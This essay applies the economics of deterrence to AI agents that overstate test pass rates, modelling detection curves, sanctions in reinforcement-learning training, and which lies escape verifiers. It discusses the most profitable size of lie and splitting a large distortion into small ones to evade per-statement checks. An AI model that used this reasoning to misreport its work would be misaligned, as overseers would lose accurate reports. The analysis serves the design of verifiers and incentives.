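# When large lies are easier to catch than small ones: detection, penalties and honesty in AI systems

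## How the expected penalty for a lie depends on its size

The chance of being caught and the loss that follows both deter a liar. Their product is the expected penalty, which economists have used since the late 1960s to study crime, pollution and tax evasion. Artificial intelligence systems now report on their own work, and other programs check some of those reports. If these checks catch large lies more often than small ones, a large lie has a higher expected penalty, even when the loss after detection is the same for both.

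Suppose an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor) writes a program, runs the tests, and reports that 90% of them pass. The verifier (any person, model or program that checks a statement) has time to rerun only ten random tests from a very large suite, and flags the report if four or more fail. If the true pass rate is 20%, about eight of the ten fail, and the verifier flags the report 99.9% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, it flags 62% of such reports. If the true rate is 88%, it flags only 2.4%, because ten tests from a suite with an 88% pass rate give almost the same results as ten from a suite with a 90% pass rate. To catch 80% of these two-point overstatements while wrongly flagging 5% of honest reports, the verifier would have to rerun about 1,500 tests.

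The size of a lie, x, is how far the statement departs from the truth, with x = 0 for an honest statement. The detection curve p(x) gives the probability that the verifier catches a lie of size x. In the example, p(2) = 0.024, p(30) = 0.62 and p(70) = 0.999. The verifier's false alarm rate, the share of honest reports it flags, is 1.3% for honest reports of 90%. The sanction s(x) is what a caught liar loses, which is a fine for a person or subtracted reward for a model in training. A penalty schedule assigns a sanction to each size of lie. If the verifier samples tests, it follows from arithmetic that p(x) rises with x. If it instead reads the agent's summary and judges whether it sounds right, p(x) may not rise, and finding out requires measuring it.

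### Distance, gain and harm

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who knows a number t between 0 and 1 and tells a receiver that it is t′. The receiver then acts on the message. The size of the lie is the distance between t and t′. Lying reduces the sender's payoff by kC(t′, t), where C might be the square of that distance and k scales the loss, which disappears when k = 0. The loss can represent penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

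The size of a lie can also be measured by what the liar gains. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) had participants draw a random number, report any number they liked, and get paid according to the report alone. If pay rises in even steps with the reported number, the gain from a lie grows with its distance from the truth. A pass mark breaks that link, because a lie of two points that reaches the mark can bring in more than a lie of forty points that falls short of it.

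A lie's size is also distinct from the harm it does. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) defines a lie by its content, as a statement that the speaker believes is false in its accepted meaning. A message is deceptive if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and the speaker does damage if he could have acted in a way that led the audience to a better decision. A lie need not deceive anyone. In Kartik's model, nearly every sender exaggerates, the receiver expects this and discounts the claim, and a sender who told the plain truth would be judged worse than he is. Conversely, an agent that writes "the great majority of tests pass" when 88% pass has not lied, so x = 0, but a hurried reader may come away with too optimistic a picture.

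The three measures can rank the same lies differently. The figures below are invented. Suppose a company releases code once its reported pass rate reaches 90%, and the agent earns 10 units of reward for a release, plus small bonuses for partial progress and for a clean run.

| Report | Distance | Gain to the agent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% claimed, 88% true | 2 points | 10 units, for the release | An hour of repairs to a menu |
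| 60% claimed, 20% true | 40 points | 2 units, for partial progress | A reviewer's wasted afternoon; no release |
| 100% claimed, 97% true | 3 points | 1 unit, for a clean run | Lost customer records, because nobody looked at the failing backup tests |

The inflated 60% is the largest lie when measured by distance, the inflated 90% when measured by gain, and the inflated 100% when measured by harm. Distance is the most practical choice for x because a verifier with the test log can measure it without guessing at motives or consequences. However, a penalty schedule based on distance may give little weight to the lost customer records.

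### The liar's payoff

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs. Raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment makes an offence less attractive, and only the product of the two matters to a risk-neutral person. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) calculate that a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both have an expected value of $1,000.

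These authors wrote about people and firms, and carrying their reasoning over to AI systems is an inference. For a lie of size x, the payoff is

U(x) = (1 − p(x)) b(x) − p(x) s(x),

where b(x) is the gain from a lie that nobody catches. A caught liar forfeits the gain and suffers the sanction as well. Honesty pays 0, so the lie is worth telling whenever U(x) is positive, which is the case as long as p(x) is smaller than b(x) / (b(x) + s(x)).

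The agent that reports its true rate of 88% as 90% gains 10 units from release and faces a flat sanction of 10 units if the lie is caught. The ten-test verifier catches this lie with probability 0.024, so the expected penalty is only 0.24 units and the expected payoff is U(2) = 0.976 × 10 − 0.024 × 10 = 9.52. If the true rate were 60%, the same claim would carry an expected penalty of 6.18 and a payoff of −2.36, and at a true rate of 20% the payoff would be −9.98. The extra expected penalty for telling a larger lie instead of a smaller one is called marginal deterrence. Between a lie of 2 points and one of 30, it is 5.94 units, all of which comes from the higher probability of detection, because the sanction is the same for both.

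Whether a caught liar forfeits the gain can decide whether a lie is worth telling. In Becker's model, a caught offender keeps the proceeds and pays the fine, so the expected payoff, leaving risk aside, is b(x) − p(x)s(x). Under that rule the 30-point lie would earn 10 − 6.18 = 3.82 and would be worth telling. Forfeiture is the natural assumption for a model in training, because the program that subtracts reward for a flagged answer can also withhold the reward it would have earned. It is less natural for a deployed agent, whose false report may have triggered a release before anyone checked it.

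The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it ignores attitudes to risk. Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally higher punishment, while those who dislike risk respond more to the punishment. Second, it sets the payoff of honesty at 0, although with a false alarm rate of 1.3% and a sanction of 10, an honest report of 90% would lose 0.13 units on average. Polinsky and Shavell note that such wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence because they reduce the advantage of complying over offending.

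The examples so far varied the truth and kept the claim at 90%, but an agent may also choose how far to exaggerate. Suppose the true pass rate is 40%, a lie of x points brings a benefit of b(x) = x/5, and the sanction stays at 10. If the verifier catches every lie with the same probability of 25%, the expected payoff is U(x) = 0.15x − 2.5. Lies of less than about 17 points have a negative expected payoff. Above that, the payoff keeps rising with the size of the lie and reaches 6.5 at a claimed 100%, so a liar who cares only about the payoff claims 100%. Now suppose detection rises with size, so that p(x) = x/100. The expected payoff becomes x/10 − x²/500, which is positive for every lie below 50 points and greatest at 25 points, where it is 1.25. The liar now claims 65%. In this example, making detection rise with size while the sanction stays flat removes the largest lies but makes small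 ones profitable.

The expected penalty can also rise with the size of a lie because the sanction rises. Kartik notes that the increasingly steep lying costs in his model would arise from a fixed probability of detection and penalties that are convex in the size of the lie, meaning that each further step from the truth adds more to the penalty than the last. If a verifier catches a small lie 10% of the time and a large one 40% of the time, and the sanction is always 10, the expected penalties are 1 and 4. They are the same if the verifier catches both lies 25% of the time and the sanctions are 4 and 16. The liar's payoff still differs between the two cases, because the chance of detection also determines how often the liar loses the gain from the lie.

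### From fines to subtracted reward

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model produces many answers and a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. When the verifier flags an answer, the training program withholds the gain and subtracts the sanction, s(x), from the reward.

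Suppose that a model in training produces a thousand reports that turn 88% into 90%. The ten-test verifier flags about 24 of them, which receive −10 each, while the other 976 receive +10. The average is 9.52, compared with 0 for honest reports, so training makes this lie more common. Of a thousand reports that turn 60% into 90%, the verifier flags about 618. The average is then −2.36, so training makes this lie less common. The payoff formula describes both results, even though neither the model nor anyone else has calculated a payoff.

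Polinsky and Shavell stress that the conduct of a person who fears a fine is predicted by the perceived probability of a sanction, not the actual one. If people take a year to notice a change in enforcement, raising the odds from 10% to 15% may achieve little for some time. The model need not know the odds at all, because training penalizes each flagged answer, so the actual frequency of flags shapes its behavior. The usual training objective is the average reward, so indifference to risk, which is a simplification for people, is close to a literal description of the plain form of the method.

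An announced fine can deter a person who has never paid one, but a subtraction from reward acts only on answers that the model has produced and the verifier has flagged. A lie that never occurs in training therefore draws no penalty. Because all answers depend on the same weights, penalties for large lies may also make small ones more or less common, an effect the formula leaves out. If a trained model's instructions describe how somebody will check its work, its answers may vary with the chance of being caught, much as a taxpayer's would. Its behavior would then depend on the information it has been given about the checks as well as on how often they succeeded in training.

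When an AI system's larger lies are more likely to be detected, whoever sets the sanctions can respond in one of three ways. They can penalise small lies more heavily to make up for the lower chance of detection. They can keep the same sanction for lies of every size and let the higher risk of detection deter large lies, since this gives those who lie anyway a reason to tell smaller ones. Or they can change the checks instead of the penalties, because liars adapt to whatever a verifier misses, which changes how likely lies of each size are to be detected.

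## The case for heavier penalties on lies that are harder to catch

Suppose a verifier catches one lie in five, and each lie that escapes earns the liar 10 units of reward. The four lies that escape for each one caught earn 40 units, so a penalty below 40 leaves the liar better off than honesty would. Lies that are harder to catch need heavier penalties because each penalty has to cancel the gains from more undetected lies.

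Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". He added a harsher rule for offences that indicate a habit. When the profit is money and the chance of detection is very small, as with frauds against the coinage, the punishment should also outweigh the profit from earlier offences that the offender probably got away with. Otherwise the practice stays profitable and the punishment is wasted.

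Polinsky and Shavell set the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula they trace to Bentham. Their $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection therefore suits an offence that does $1,000 of harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this rule the multiplier principle and credits Becker with much of its modern prominence.

The usual form of the principle takes the probability of detection as fixed. Craswell considers offences for which punishment becomes more likely as the offence gets worse. For example, police are more likely to stop a driver going thirty miles per hour over the limit than one going five over, and investigators may spend more time tracing a large leak of toxic waste than a small one. A court that follows the principle must then calculate a separate multiplier for each offender, and the mildest offenders get the largest one.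 Lies fit this description if p(x) rises with x. Applying the principle to an AI system's lies is again an inference.

### The sanction that deters every lie

Polinsky and Shavell's fine works like a price. An offender who gains more than the harm he does will pay it and go ahead, and in their framework that is the right result. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, distinguishes this rule from "enough punishment to deter" and shows that both are special cases of a more general one. The deterrence rule fits better here, because a developer who wants accurate test reports has no reason to accept false ones when the liar gains the most from them. Under that rule, the sanction depends on the liar's gain instead of the harm.

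With the payoff U(x) = (1 − p(x)) b(x) − p(x) s(x), a lie is no better than honesty when U(x) is zero or less. Rearranging gives

s(x) ≥ b(x) (1 − p(x)) / p(x).

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of escapes per catch, which is 4 when p = 0.2 and 99 when p = 0.01. The smallest sufficient sanction is therefore the gain multiplied by the escapes per catch. If a caught liar kept the gain, the sanction would have to be b(x)/p(x), which is larger by b(x).

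A sanction set at the minimum needed to deter a lie leaves no room for error. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) makes a similar point about penalties that only take away an offender's gains. If an act brings in $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm, a court that estimates the gain at $950 leaves the offender $50 ahead. Likewise, when p = 0.2, a sanction of 2 exactly offsets a gain of 0.5. If the developer sets that sanction but the gain is really 0.55, the lie earns 0.04 on average, so training makes it more common.

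Now let the size of a lie run from 0 to 1, and let the gain equal the size, so that b(x) = x. The smallest sufficient sanctions for three detection curves are:

| Detection curve | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| p = x | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| p = x² | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.21 |

With constant detection, the sanction rises with the size of the lie because the gain does. The other two schedules punish small lies more than large ones. When p = x², the verifier catches a lie of 0.1 once in a hundred times, so the sanction must be 9.9 to cancel the gains from the 99 lies that escape. It catches a lie of 0.9 81 times in a hundred, so the 19 that escape gain 17.1 in total, and a sanction of about 0.21 per catch is enough to cancel that. Detection follows this curve if the verifier flags a report only when two independent reviewers both object, and each objects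 with probability x.

### What happens as lies get smaller

As a lie shrinks, its gain falls and the number of escapes per catch rises. Whether the required sanction rises or falls depends on which changes faster. Suppose that for small lies the chance of detection, p(x), is close to cxᵃ, where c is a constant. Halving a lie then halves the chance of detection if a = 1, cuts it to a quarter of its original value if a = 2, and cuts it to about 71% of that value if a = ½. Nearly all very small lies escape, so the number of escapes per catch is close to 1/p(x), and the required sanction is close to x/(cxᵃ), or x¹⁻ᵃ/c.

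As the lie shrinks to nothing, this sanction vanishes if a is below 1, tends to the constant 1/c if a = 1, and grows without limit if a is above 1. For lies of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the required sanctions are 0.22, 0.09 and 0.03 if p = √x; 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 if p = x; and 9.9, about 100 and about 1,000 if p = x². The case for punishing the smallest lies most heavily therefore holds only if the probability of detection falls at least as fast as the gain.

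A pass mark makes that condition easy to meet, because the gain does not fall at all as the lie gets smaller. The agent earns 10 units for a release once its report reaches 90%, whether it lied by 2 points or by 70 to get there. The ten-test verifier catches the 2-point lie with probability 0.024, so the sanction would have to be about 407 units to deter it. A sanction of 6.2 units is enough for the 30-point lie, and 0.01 units is enough for the 70-point lie.

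Whoever sets such a schedule has to know the detection curve. Shavell describes how hard this is. To fine a restaurant over an unsafe kitchen, a court must estimate the chances of an inspection, an employee's report and a customer's complaint. Craswell adds that the parties would fight over the estimate. A defendant who did $5 million of damage could cut the penalty from $25 million to $20 million by persuading the court that the chance of punishment was 25% rather than 20%. He finds that true case-by-case multipliers are very rare in practice. American antitrust law, for example, triples the damages for every defendant, and drivers who run a stop sign typically all pay the same fine.

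A developer can estimate detection rates better than a court can, because she can plant false statements of known size and count how many the verifier flags. Her estimate of the required sanction is still least reliable for small lies, which need the heaviest sanctions. If she plants 1,000 lies of size 0.1, a verifier with p = x² would flag about ten, give or take three, which puts the required sanction between about 7.6 and 14. With 1,000 lies of size 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.19 and 0.23.

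### When the sanction has a ceiling

A fine cannot take more than the offender owns. Shavell gives the example of a person with $5,000 who would gain $100 from an act that carries a 1% chance of a sanction. Even a fine of the full $5,000 would have an expected cost of only $50, so no fine can deter him. Craswell notes that very large penalties can weaken deterrence, because they give firms a reason to operate with less capital and so have less to lose.

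Suppose that no lie can draw a sanction of more than 2. With p = x², a liar who faces this maximum has an expected payoff of

x(1 − x²) − 2x² = x(1 − 2x − x²),

which is positive for every lie smaller than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The best lie is about 0.22. The verifier catches it less than 5% of the time, and it earns 0.11 on average. A ceiling of 10 would shrink the profitable range to lies below about 0.10, and the best lie would be about 0.05, with an average payoff of 0.025. However high the ceiling, some small lies remain profitable.

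The same ceiling has a different effect if the chance of detection does not depend on the size of the lie. With p = 0.2 and a maximum sanction of 2, every lie above 0.5 has a positive expected gain, and the largest lie has the highest. With p = x, the required sanction never exceeds 1, so a ceiling of 2 makes no difference.

One response is to tolerate the small lies that remain. Polinsky and Shavell show that some underdeterrence is worth accepting when enforcement is costly, because the offenders on the margin gain almost as much as the harm they cause. But a liar may gain much less than the harm the lie causes. The agent that claimed a 100% pass rate when the truth was 97% gained 1 unit, while the company lost its customer records.

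The other response is to catch more of the small lies. For offenders with limited assets, Craswell describes raising the penalty as high as it can go, then making up the shortfall with better enforcement. If the penalty is capped at 2, deterring a lie of 0.1 requires a detection probability of 4.8%, but p = x² gives only 1%. Deterring a lie of 0.01 requires about 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% that p = x² gives.

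A training program can subtract any amount from a reward, whereas a fine is limited by what the offender can pay. The economists do not discuss this case, but the mechanics of reinforcement learning suggest that the useful range of penalties is still limited, because rare, heavy penalties make the training signal noisy. With p = x², a lie of 0.1 earns +0.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −9.9 in the other. The average is zero, as intended, but the standard deviation is about 1, ten times the gain. If a training step contains 64 such lies, there is a slightly better than even chance that the verifier flags none of them, and in that step lying earns more than answering honestly. In the remaining steps, one or two flagged answers can outweigh everything else. Developers can limit these swings by clipping rewards to a fixed range, but this also caps the penalty.

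Some training methods cap the effective penalty without anyone choosing a cap. They generate a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of sixteen receives a penalty and the other fifteen earn equal rewards, the penalised answer's rescaled score is −3.9, whether the penalty was 10 or 1,000.

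Very high sanctions also fall on honest reports. Craswell points out that a penalty can rise indefinitely without side effects only if those who comply are sure never to incur it. The ten-test verifier wrongly flags 1.3% of honest reports of a 90% pass rate. With a sanction of 407, an honest agent would lose about 5 units per report on average, half of what a release earns. A model trained this way might stop stating pass rates.

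### Small distortions and outright fabrications

With p = x², a liar who shaded a result by a tenth loses 9.9 units under the schedule, while one who made up nearly all of it loses 0.21. Craswell finds the same pattern in the case of toxic waste, where the firm that does less damage pays the larger penalty. A firm that takes no extra precautions does $6 million of damage when a leak occurs and has a 25% chance of having to pay, so the damages are multiplied by four, to $24 million. A firm that takes them does $5 million of damage and has a 10% chance of having to pay, so the damages are multiplied by ten, to $50 million. Shavell notes that most people might think $10 or $20 a fair fine for littering, although deterrence could require $200 because the police so rarely catch anyone.

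Some critics hold that justice limits what the state may do to an offender, whatever the effect on deterrence. Others worry that people who see the careful firm pay twice as much may conclude that it behaved worse. Craswell also mentions that jurors, judges and prosecutors are sometimes reluctant to impose penalties that seem too large. If human reviewers of AI output were similarly reluctant and let rounded figures pass, p would fall for small lies, and the sanction needed to deter them would rise further.

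Defenders of the multiplier reply that expected penalties should be proportionate, but actual ones need not be. Once a leak has occurred, the careless firm can expect to pay 25% of $24 million, or $6 million, and the careful firm 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, so the worse conduct has the higher expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2010) concludes that a defendant may owe them without having done anything egregious, because they make up for the times he escaped liability. On this view, a heavy sanction for shading does not imply that shading is especially wrong. Setting the award is harder for courts that also care about retribution. Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency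 Concerns in Punitive Damages*, finds that combining the two aims sometimes calls for an award between the levels that each would justify alone, and sometimes for one above or below both.

For lies, the reply works only if the forfeited gain counts as part of the penalty. With p = x², the expected sanctions for lies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.10, 0.38 and 0.17, so the largest lie has a lower expected sanction than the middle one. Adding the gain that a caught liar forfeits brings the expected losses to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, in proportion to the size of the lie. Counting the forfeited gain also weakens the objection. With p = x, every caught liar loses a total of 1 unit, made up of 0.1 of gain and 0.9 of sanction for the small lie, and 0.9 of gain and 0.1 of sanction for the large one. Being caught in a smaller lie leads to a larger total loss only where detection falls faster than the gain as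 lies get smaller. With p = x², for example, the total losses on being caught are 10, 2 and 1.1.

How far the objection applies to AI training is again a matter of inference. The argument from justice concerns people who suffer a punishment, and lowering an answer's score is not obviously a punishment in that sense. The worry about teaching the wrong lesson applies more directly, because the expected penalties are correct only on average, over many answers. In a short training run, the penalty for a single flagged rounding could shift the model's weights far more than the penalty for a flagged fabrication.

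A developer can also remove the inversion without losing any deterrence, because the schedule sets the smallest sufficient sanction for each lie and a larger one deters at least as well. Bentham's rule that punishment should never exceed what is necessary is a reason to keep sanctions for large lies low, and so is the harm to honest reports, but deterrence does not require low sanctions. If p = x, a flat sanction of 1 deters lies of every size. If p = x² and the ceiling is 2, a flat sanction of 2 makes all lies above 0.41 unprofitable and leaves smaller ones as profitable as they were under the capped schedule. With a flat sanction, any marginal deterrence comes from the detection curve alone.

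## The case for letting large lies carry the higher risk

Equal punishment for small and large offences gives an offender no reason to stop at the small one. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Stigler finds the same problem in Becker's formula for the expected utility of a crime. If the amount stolen grows while the chance of conviction and the fine stay the same, the crime becomes more attractive. He concludes that both the penalty and the chance of detection must rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that a larger crime never brings a larger net gain.

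If a verifier catches large lies more often, they carry a higher expected penalty even under a flat sanction. Stigler similarly expects the state to pursue people who commit large crimes more tenaciously. A developer could therefore keep sanctions modest and uniform, since a system that lies anyway would still have a reason to keep the lie small. Extending the argument from criminals to AI systems is an inference.

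If harm grows faster than the size of a lie, it is better for the lies that remain to be small. Stigler thinks harm grows this way for theft, so that stealing $1,000 does more than twice the harm of stealing $500, because each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. If a lie of size x does harm x², halving its size removes three quarters of the harm. But some small lies do great harm, as when the agent rounded 97% up to 100% and the company lost its customer records as a result.

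A schedule that sets the smallest sufficient sanction for each size of lie gives every lie an expected payoff of exactly zero, so it does not steer liars toward small lies if their gain turns out larger than the developer assumed. Suppose that a lie of size x is detected with probability p = x², and that the developer assumes a gain of x when it is really 1.1x. The expected payoff is then 0.1x(1 − x²), which is greatest at x = 0.58. Under a flat sanction of 2, the same liar does best with a lie of size 0.23. His expected payoff is higher (0.13 instead of 0.04), but the lie is less than half the size. A flat sanction also favors smaller lies without an exact estimate of the detection curve, as long as the curve rises steeply enough.

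### Leniency when detection is the same for every act

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) works out the best penalties for people who can choose how serious an offence to commit. The authority monitors all acts at the same rate but may punish them at different rates. It finds that for less harmful acts, the extra expected penalty for a slightly worse act should be less than the extra harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the answer depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

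In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) summarise the reasoning. People differ in how much they gain from breaking the law, and each picks the act with the greatest difference between gain and expected penalty. To move someone to a milder act, the authority has to raise the expected penalty for every worse act. Penalties have a maximum in this model. Without one, the authority could achieve any pattern of deterrence at almost no cost by combining very little monitoring with very steep penalties.

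Leniency toward small lies can reduce harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a verifier has a 25% chance of catching any lie, and a caught liar keeps the gain. The largest possible sanction is 8, so the expected penalty for a lie is at most 2. A small lie does 1 unit of harm and a large one does 6. Liar A gains 0.7 from the small lie and 2.5 from the large one, so the large lie leaves him at least 0.5 ahead even under the maximum sanction. If the sanction for the small lie were 4, its expected penalty would equal its harm of 1. That is more than A would gain from it, so he would tell the large lie. If the sanction were 0.4, the expected penalty would be 0.1 and the small lie would earn him 0.6. He would switch to the small lie, and the harm would fall from 6 to 1.

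In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) point out a drawback of this policy. Milder penalties for moderate offences attract people who would otherwise have committed none. Suppose liar B gains 0.4 from the small lie and 1 from the large one. He stays honest when the sanction for the small lie is 4, but tells the small lie when the sanction is 0.4. Each A who switches from the large lie to the small one saves 5 units of harm, and each B who starts telling the small lie adds 1, so leniency is worthwhile unless there are more than five Bs for every A.

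California's Three Strikes law of 1994 offers some evidence on flat penalties. Under the law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies could get twenty-five years to life for a further felony, even a minor one, according to Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*. The working paper *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* estimates that the law reduced participation in crime by 28% among offenders who faced a third strike. But among the same offenders, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the flatter penalties.

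The size of the law's deterrent effect is disputed. Open Philanthropy reanalysed data from another study of the law, by Helland and Tabarrok, and found that the apparent effect was largely confined to drug crimes. It may also have reflected differences between the two groups of offenders compared. Crino and colleagues compare American states using data on 7,963 prison inmates, and find that inmates in states with steeper penalty schedules tended to have committed less serious crimes. This is a correlation among people who went to prison, so it leaves out anyone the penalties deterred or the police never caught.

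### What changes when detection depends on size

In Mookherjee and Png's model, the authority monitors every act at the same rate, so only graded sanctions can make the expected penalty rise with harm. That premise no longer holds if larger lies are more likely to be caught, and the effect on liars A and B depends on where the difference in detection comes from. If the verifier still catches the small lie 25% of the time but now catches the large one 50% of the time, a flat sanction of 8 gives an expected penalty of 2 for the small lie and 4 for the large one. Neither A nor B then lies, so leniency has no purpose.

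If the verifier instead catches the large lie 25% of the time and the small one only 1% of the time, the same sanction carries expected penalties of 2 and 0.08. A switches to the small lie, and B tells it too. The result is the same as under the lenient schedule, but here the leniency comes from the verifier's weakness, not from anyone's choice. If a developer also lowered the sanction for small lies, their expected penalty would fall below 0.08.

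In other models too, graded sanctions matter less when detection varies. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1989) shows that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several harmful acts. This result requires that people are equally likely to be caught for each act. If the authority can direct its effort at each act separately, the optimal sanctions are equal for all the acts.

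*Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) distinguishes monitoring, which cannot depend on how serious an offence is, from investigation, which can. If investigation is too costly, or people do not report some offences adequately, the paper recommends that the authority deter small offences by monitoring alone, with graduated fines. For large offences, it should set maximal fines and vary the rate of investigation with the seriousness of the offence. Similarly, an AI developer could use a monitor that needs little compute to read every report and subtract a little reward for small overstatements. A suspiciously large claim would trigger a full rerun of the tests and risk the heaviest sanction.

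These results favour a uniform sanction for offences that the authority can investigate separately, but not a modest one. Bond and Hagerty note that once monitoring can vary with the severity of the offence, the standard argument for maximal penalties applies again, because the monitoring provides the marginal deterrence. Modest penalties then need another justification, such as the risk of punishing honest reports that the verifier flags by mistake.

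Bond and Hagerty's model provides another reason for lighter penalties on moderate offences. Two people each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one, and the authority can investigate only the person who looks worse. Suppose the maximum penalty is 10. Someone who commits a severe crime alone might face a 90% chance of investigation, for an expected penalty of 9. If both people commit severe crimes, each faces a 50% chance and an expected penalty of 5. If each would gain 7 from a severe crime, both may stay honest or both may offend, depending on what each expects the other to do.

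Some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always does more good than harm when both potential offenders commit crimes, which Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave. But a reduction often does more harm than good if both would otherwise have stayed honest. AI agents that share a verifier with a fixed number of checks could be in a similar position, since one agent's large lie draws checks away from the others.

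### Why a steep curve deters even when penalties are low

Many people pay their taxes although audits are rare and fines are low. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, explain this with a detection probability that depends on how much income a person reports. A taxpayer with true income ȳ reports y and pays tax on it at the rate τ. The authority detects the hidden income, ȳ − y, with probability p(y), which falls as reported income rises. It then collects the evaded tax plus a penalty of θ times that tax. The taxpayer's expected income after tax is

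u = (1 − p(y))[ȳ − τy] + p(y)[ȳ(1 − τ) − θτ(ȳ − y)],

which simplifies to

u = ȳ − τy − p(y)(1 + θ)τ(ȳ − y).

Reporting one more dollar costs τ in tax and brings two savings. The dollar itself is no longer at risk, which saves p(y)(1 + θ)τ. The chance of detection also falls slightly for all the income that remains hidden, which saves −p′(y)(ȳ − y)(1 + θ)τ, where p′(y) is the slope of the detection probability and is negative. At the taxpayer's best report, the cost equals the savings. Dividing both by τ gives

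[p(y) − p′(y)(ȳ − y)](1 + θ) = 1.

If detection did not depend on the report, p′(y) would be zero, and with a 10% chance of detection, hiding another dollar would pay unless the penalty was at least nine times the evaded tax. When the chance of detection rises steeply with hidden income, hiding another dollar also endangers the tax already saved. Kleven and colleagues measure this steepness by ε, the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when hidden income rises by 1%, and rewrite the condition as p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1. With p = 10% and ε = 9, hiding another dollar no longer pays even without a penalty, because the taxpayer risks losing the tax saved so far.

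The curve is steep because employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, which can check those figures against the tax return. Suppose a person earns $95,000 in wages and $5,000 in cash and pays tax at 30%. The authority has a 5% chance of catching them if they hide only the cash and a 99% chance if they hide the wages too, and it charges no penalty. Hiding the cash then saves $1,425 on average, while hiding everything saves only $300. The model therefore predicts little evasion overall but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reports, and the paper's audits of Danish taxpayers confirm this.

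### The most profitable lie

The same reasoning applies to a lie of size x if x takes the place of the hidden income. Let the gain be x, let the verifier catch the lie with probability p = x, and let the sanction be proportional to its size, so that s = θx. The expected payoff is

U(x) = (1 − x)x − x · θx = x − (1 + θ)x².

Its slope is 1 − 2(1 + θ)x, which is zero at x = 1/(2(1 + θ)). The most profitable lie is therefore 0.5 when θ = 0, 0.25 when θ = 1 and 0.05 when θ = 9. If harm is x², the harm falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and then to 0.0025. Two other detection curves give different sizes:

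| Penalty rate θ | p = √x | p = x | p = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The most profitable lie is largest when p = x², because that verifier rarely catches small or middling lies. If detection did not depend on size, a proportional sanction would produce either the largest possible lie or none. With p = 0.25, the expected payoff is x(1 − 0.25(1 + θ)), so the liar tells the largest possible lie if θ is below 3 and the truth if it is above 3. When the chance of detection rises with the size of the lie, the most profitable lie shrinks gradually as θ increases, so a developer who somewhat misjudges the liar's gain gets a somewhat larger lie instead of the largest.

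The most profitable lie never shrinks to zero, however high θ is, because the chance of detection and the sanction both approach zero as the lie gets smaller. A tiny lie therefore keeps nearly all of its gain. A flat sanction can do better on some detection curves. With p = x, the most profitable lie under a flat sanction is (1 − s)/2. Sanctions of 0.5 and 0.9 also reduce it to 0.25 and 0.05, and a sanction of 1 deters every lie. A developer who chooses the proportional schedule on this curve gives up complete deterrence in return for lighter penalties on small misstatements, some of which may be honest mistakes.

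With p = x and θ = 1, lies of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05 earn 0.08, 0.125 and 0.045 on average. Training would therefore move a model towards overstating its results by 0.25, the most profitable amount, whether it started at 0.4 or at 0.05. The upward drift from 0.05 resembles the cost that Bond and Hagerty describe, in which leniency draws in people who would have stayed honest. The effect could be more serious for a model than for a population of people, because a single set of weights produces all the reports.

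### Splitting a large lie into small ones

The main objection to relying on the detection curve is that a liar can spread a large distortion over several statements. With p = x and no sanction, one lie of 0.5 earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the verifier checks each statement separately, two lies of 0.25 earn 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, five lies of 0.1 earn 0.45, and fifty lies of 0.01 earn 0.495, nearly the full 0.5.

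Stigler reaches the opposite conclusion for thieves. If each crime carries the same chance of detection p, the chance of at least one conviction in n crimes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. By this measure, a criminal does better with a few very large thefts. The incentive can reverse if larger lies are more likely to be detected. If the chance of detection equals the size of the lie (p = x), two lies of size 0.25 would both escape detection 56% of the time, while one lie of size 0.5 would escape 50% of the time. Two small lies would therefore be safer than one large one even if the liar lost everything when caught once.

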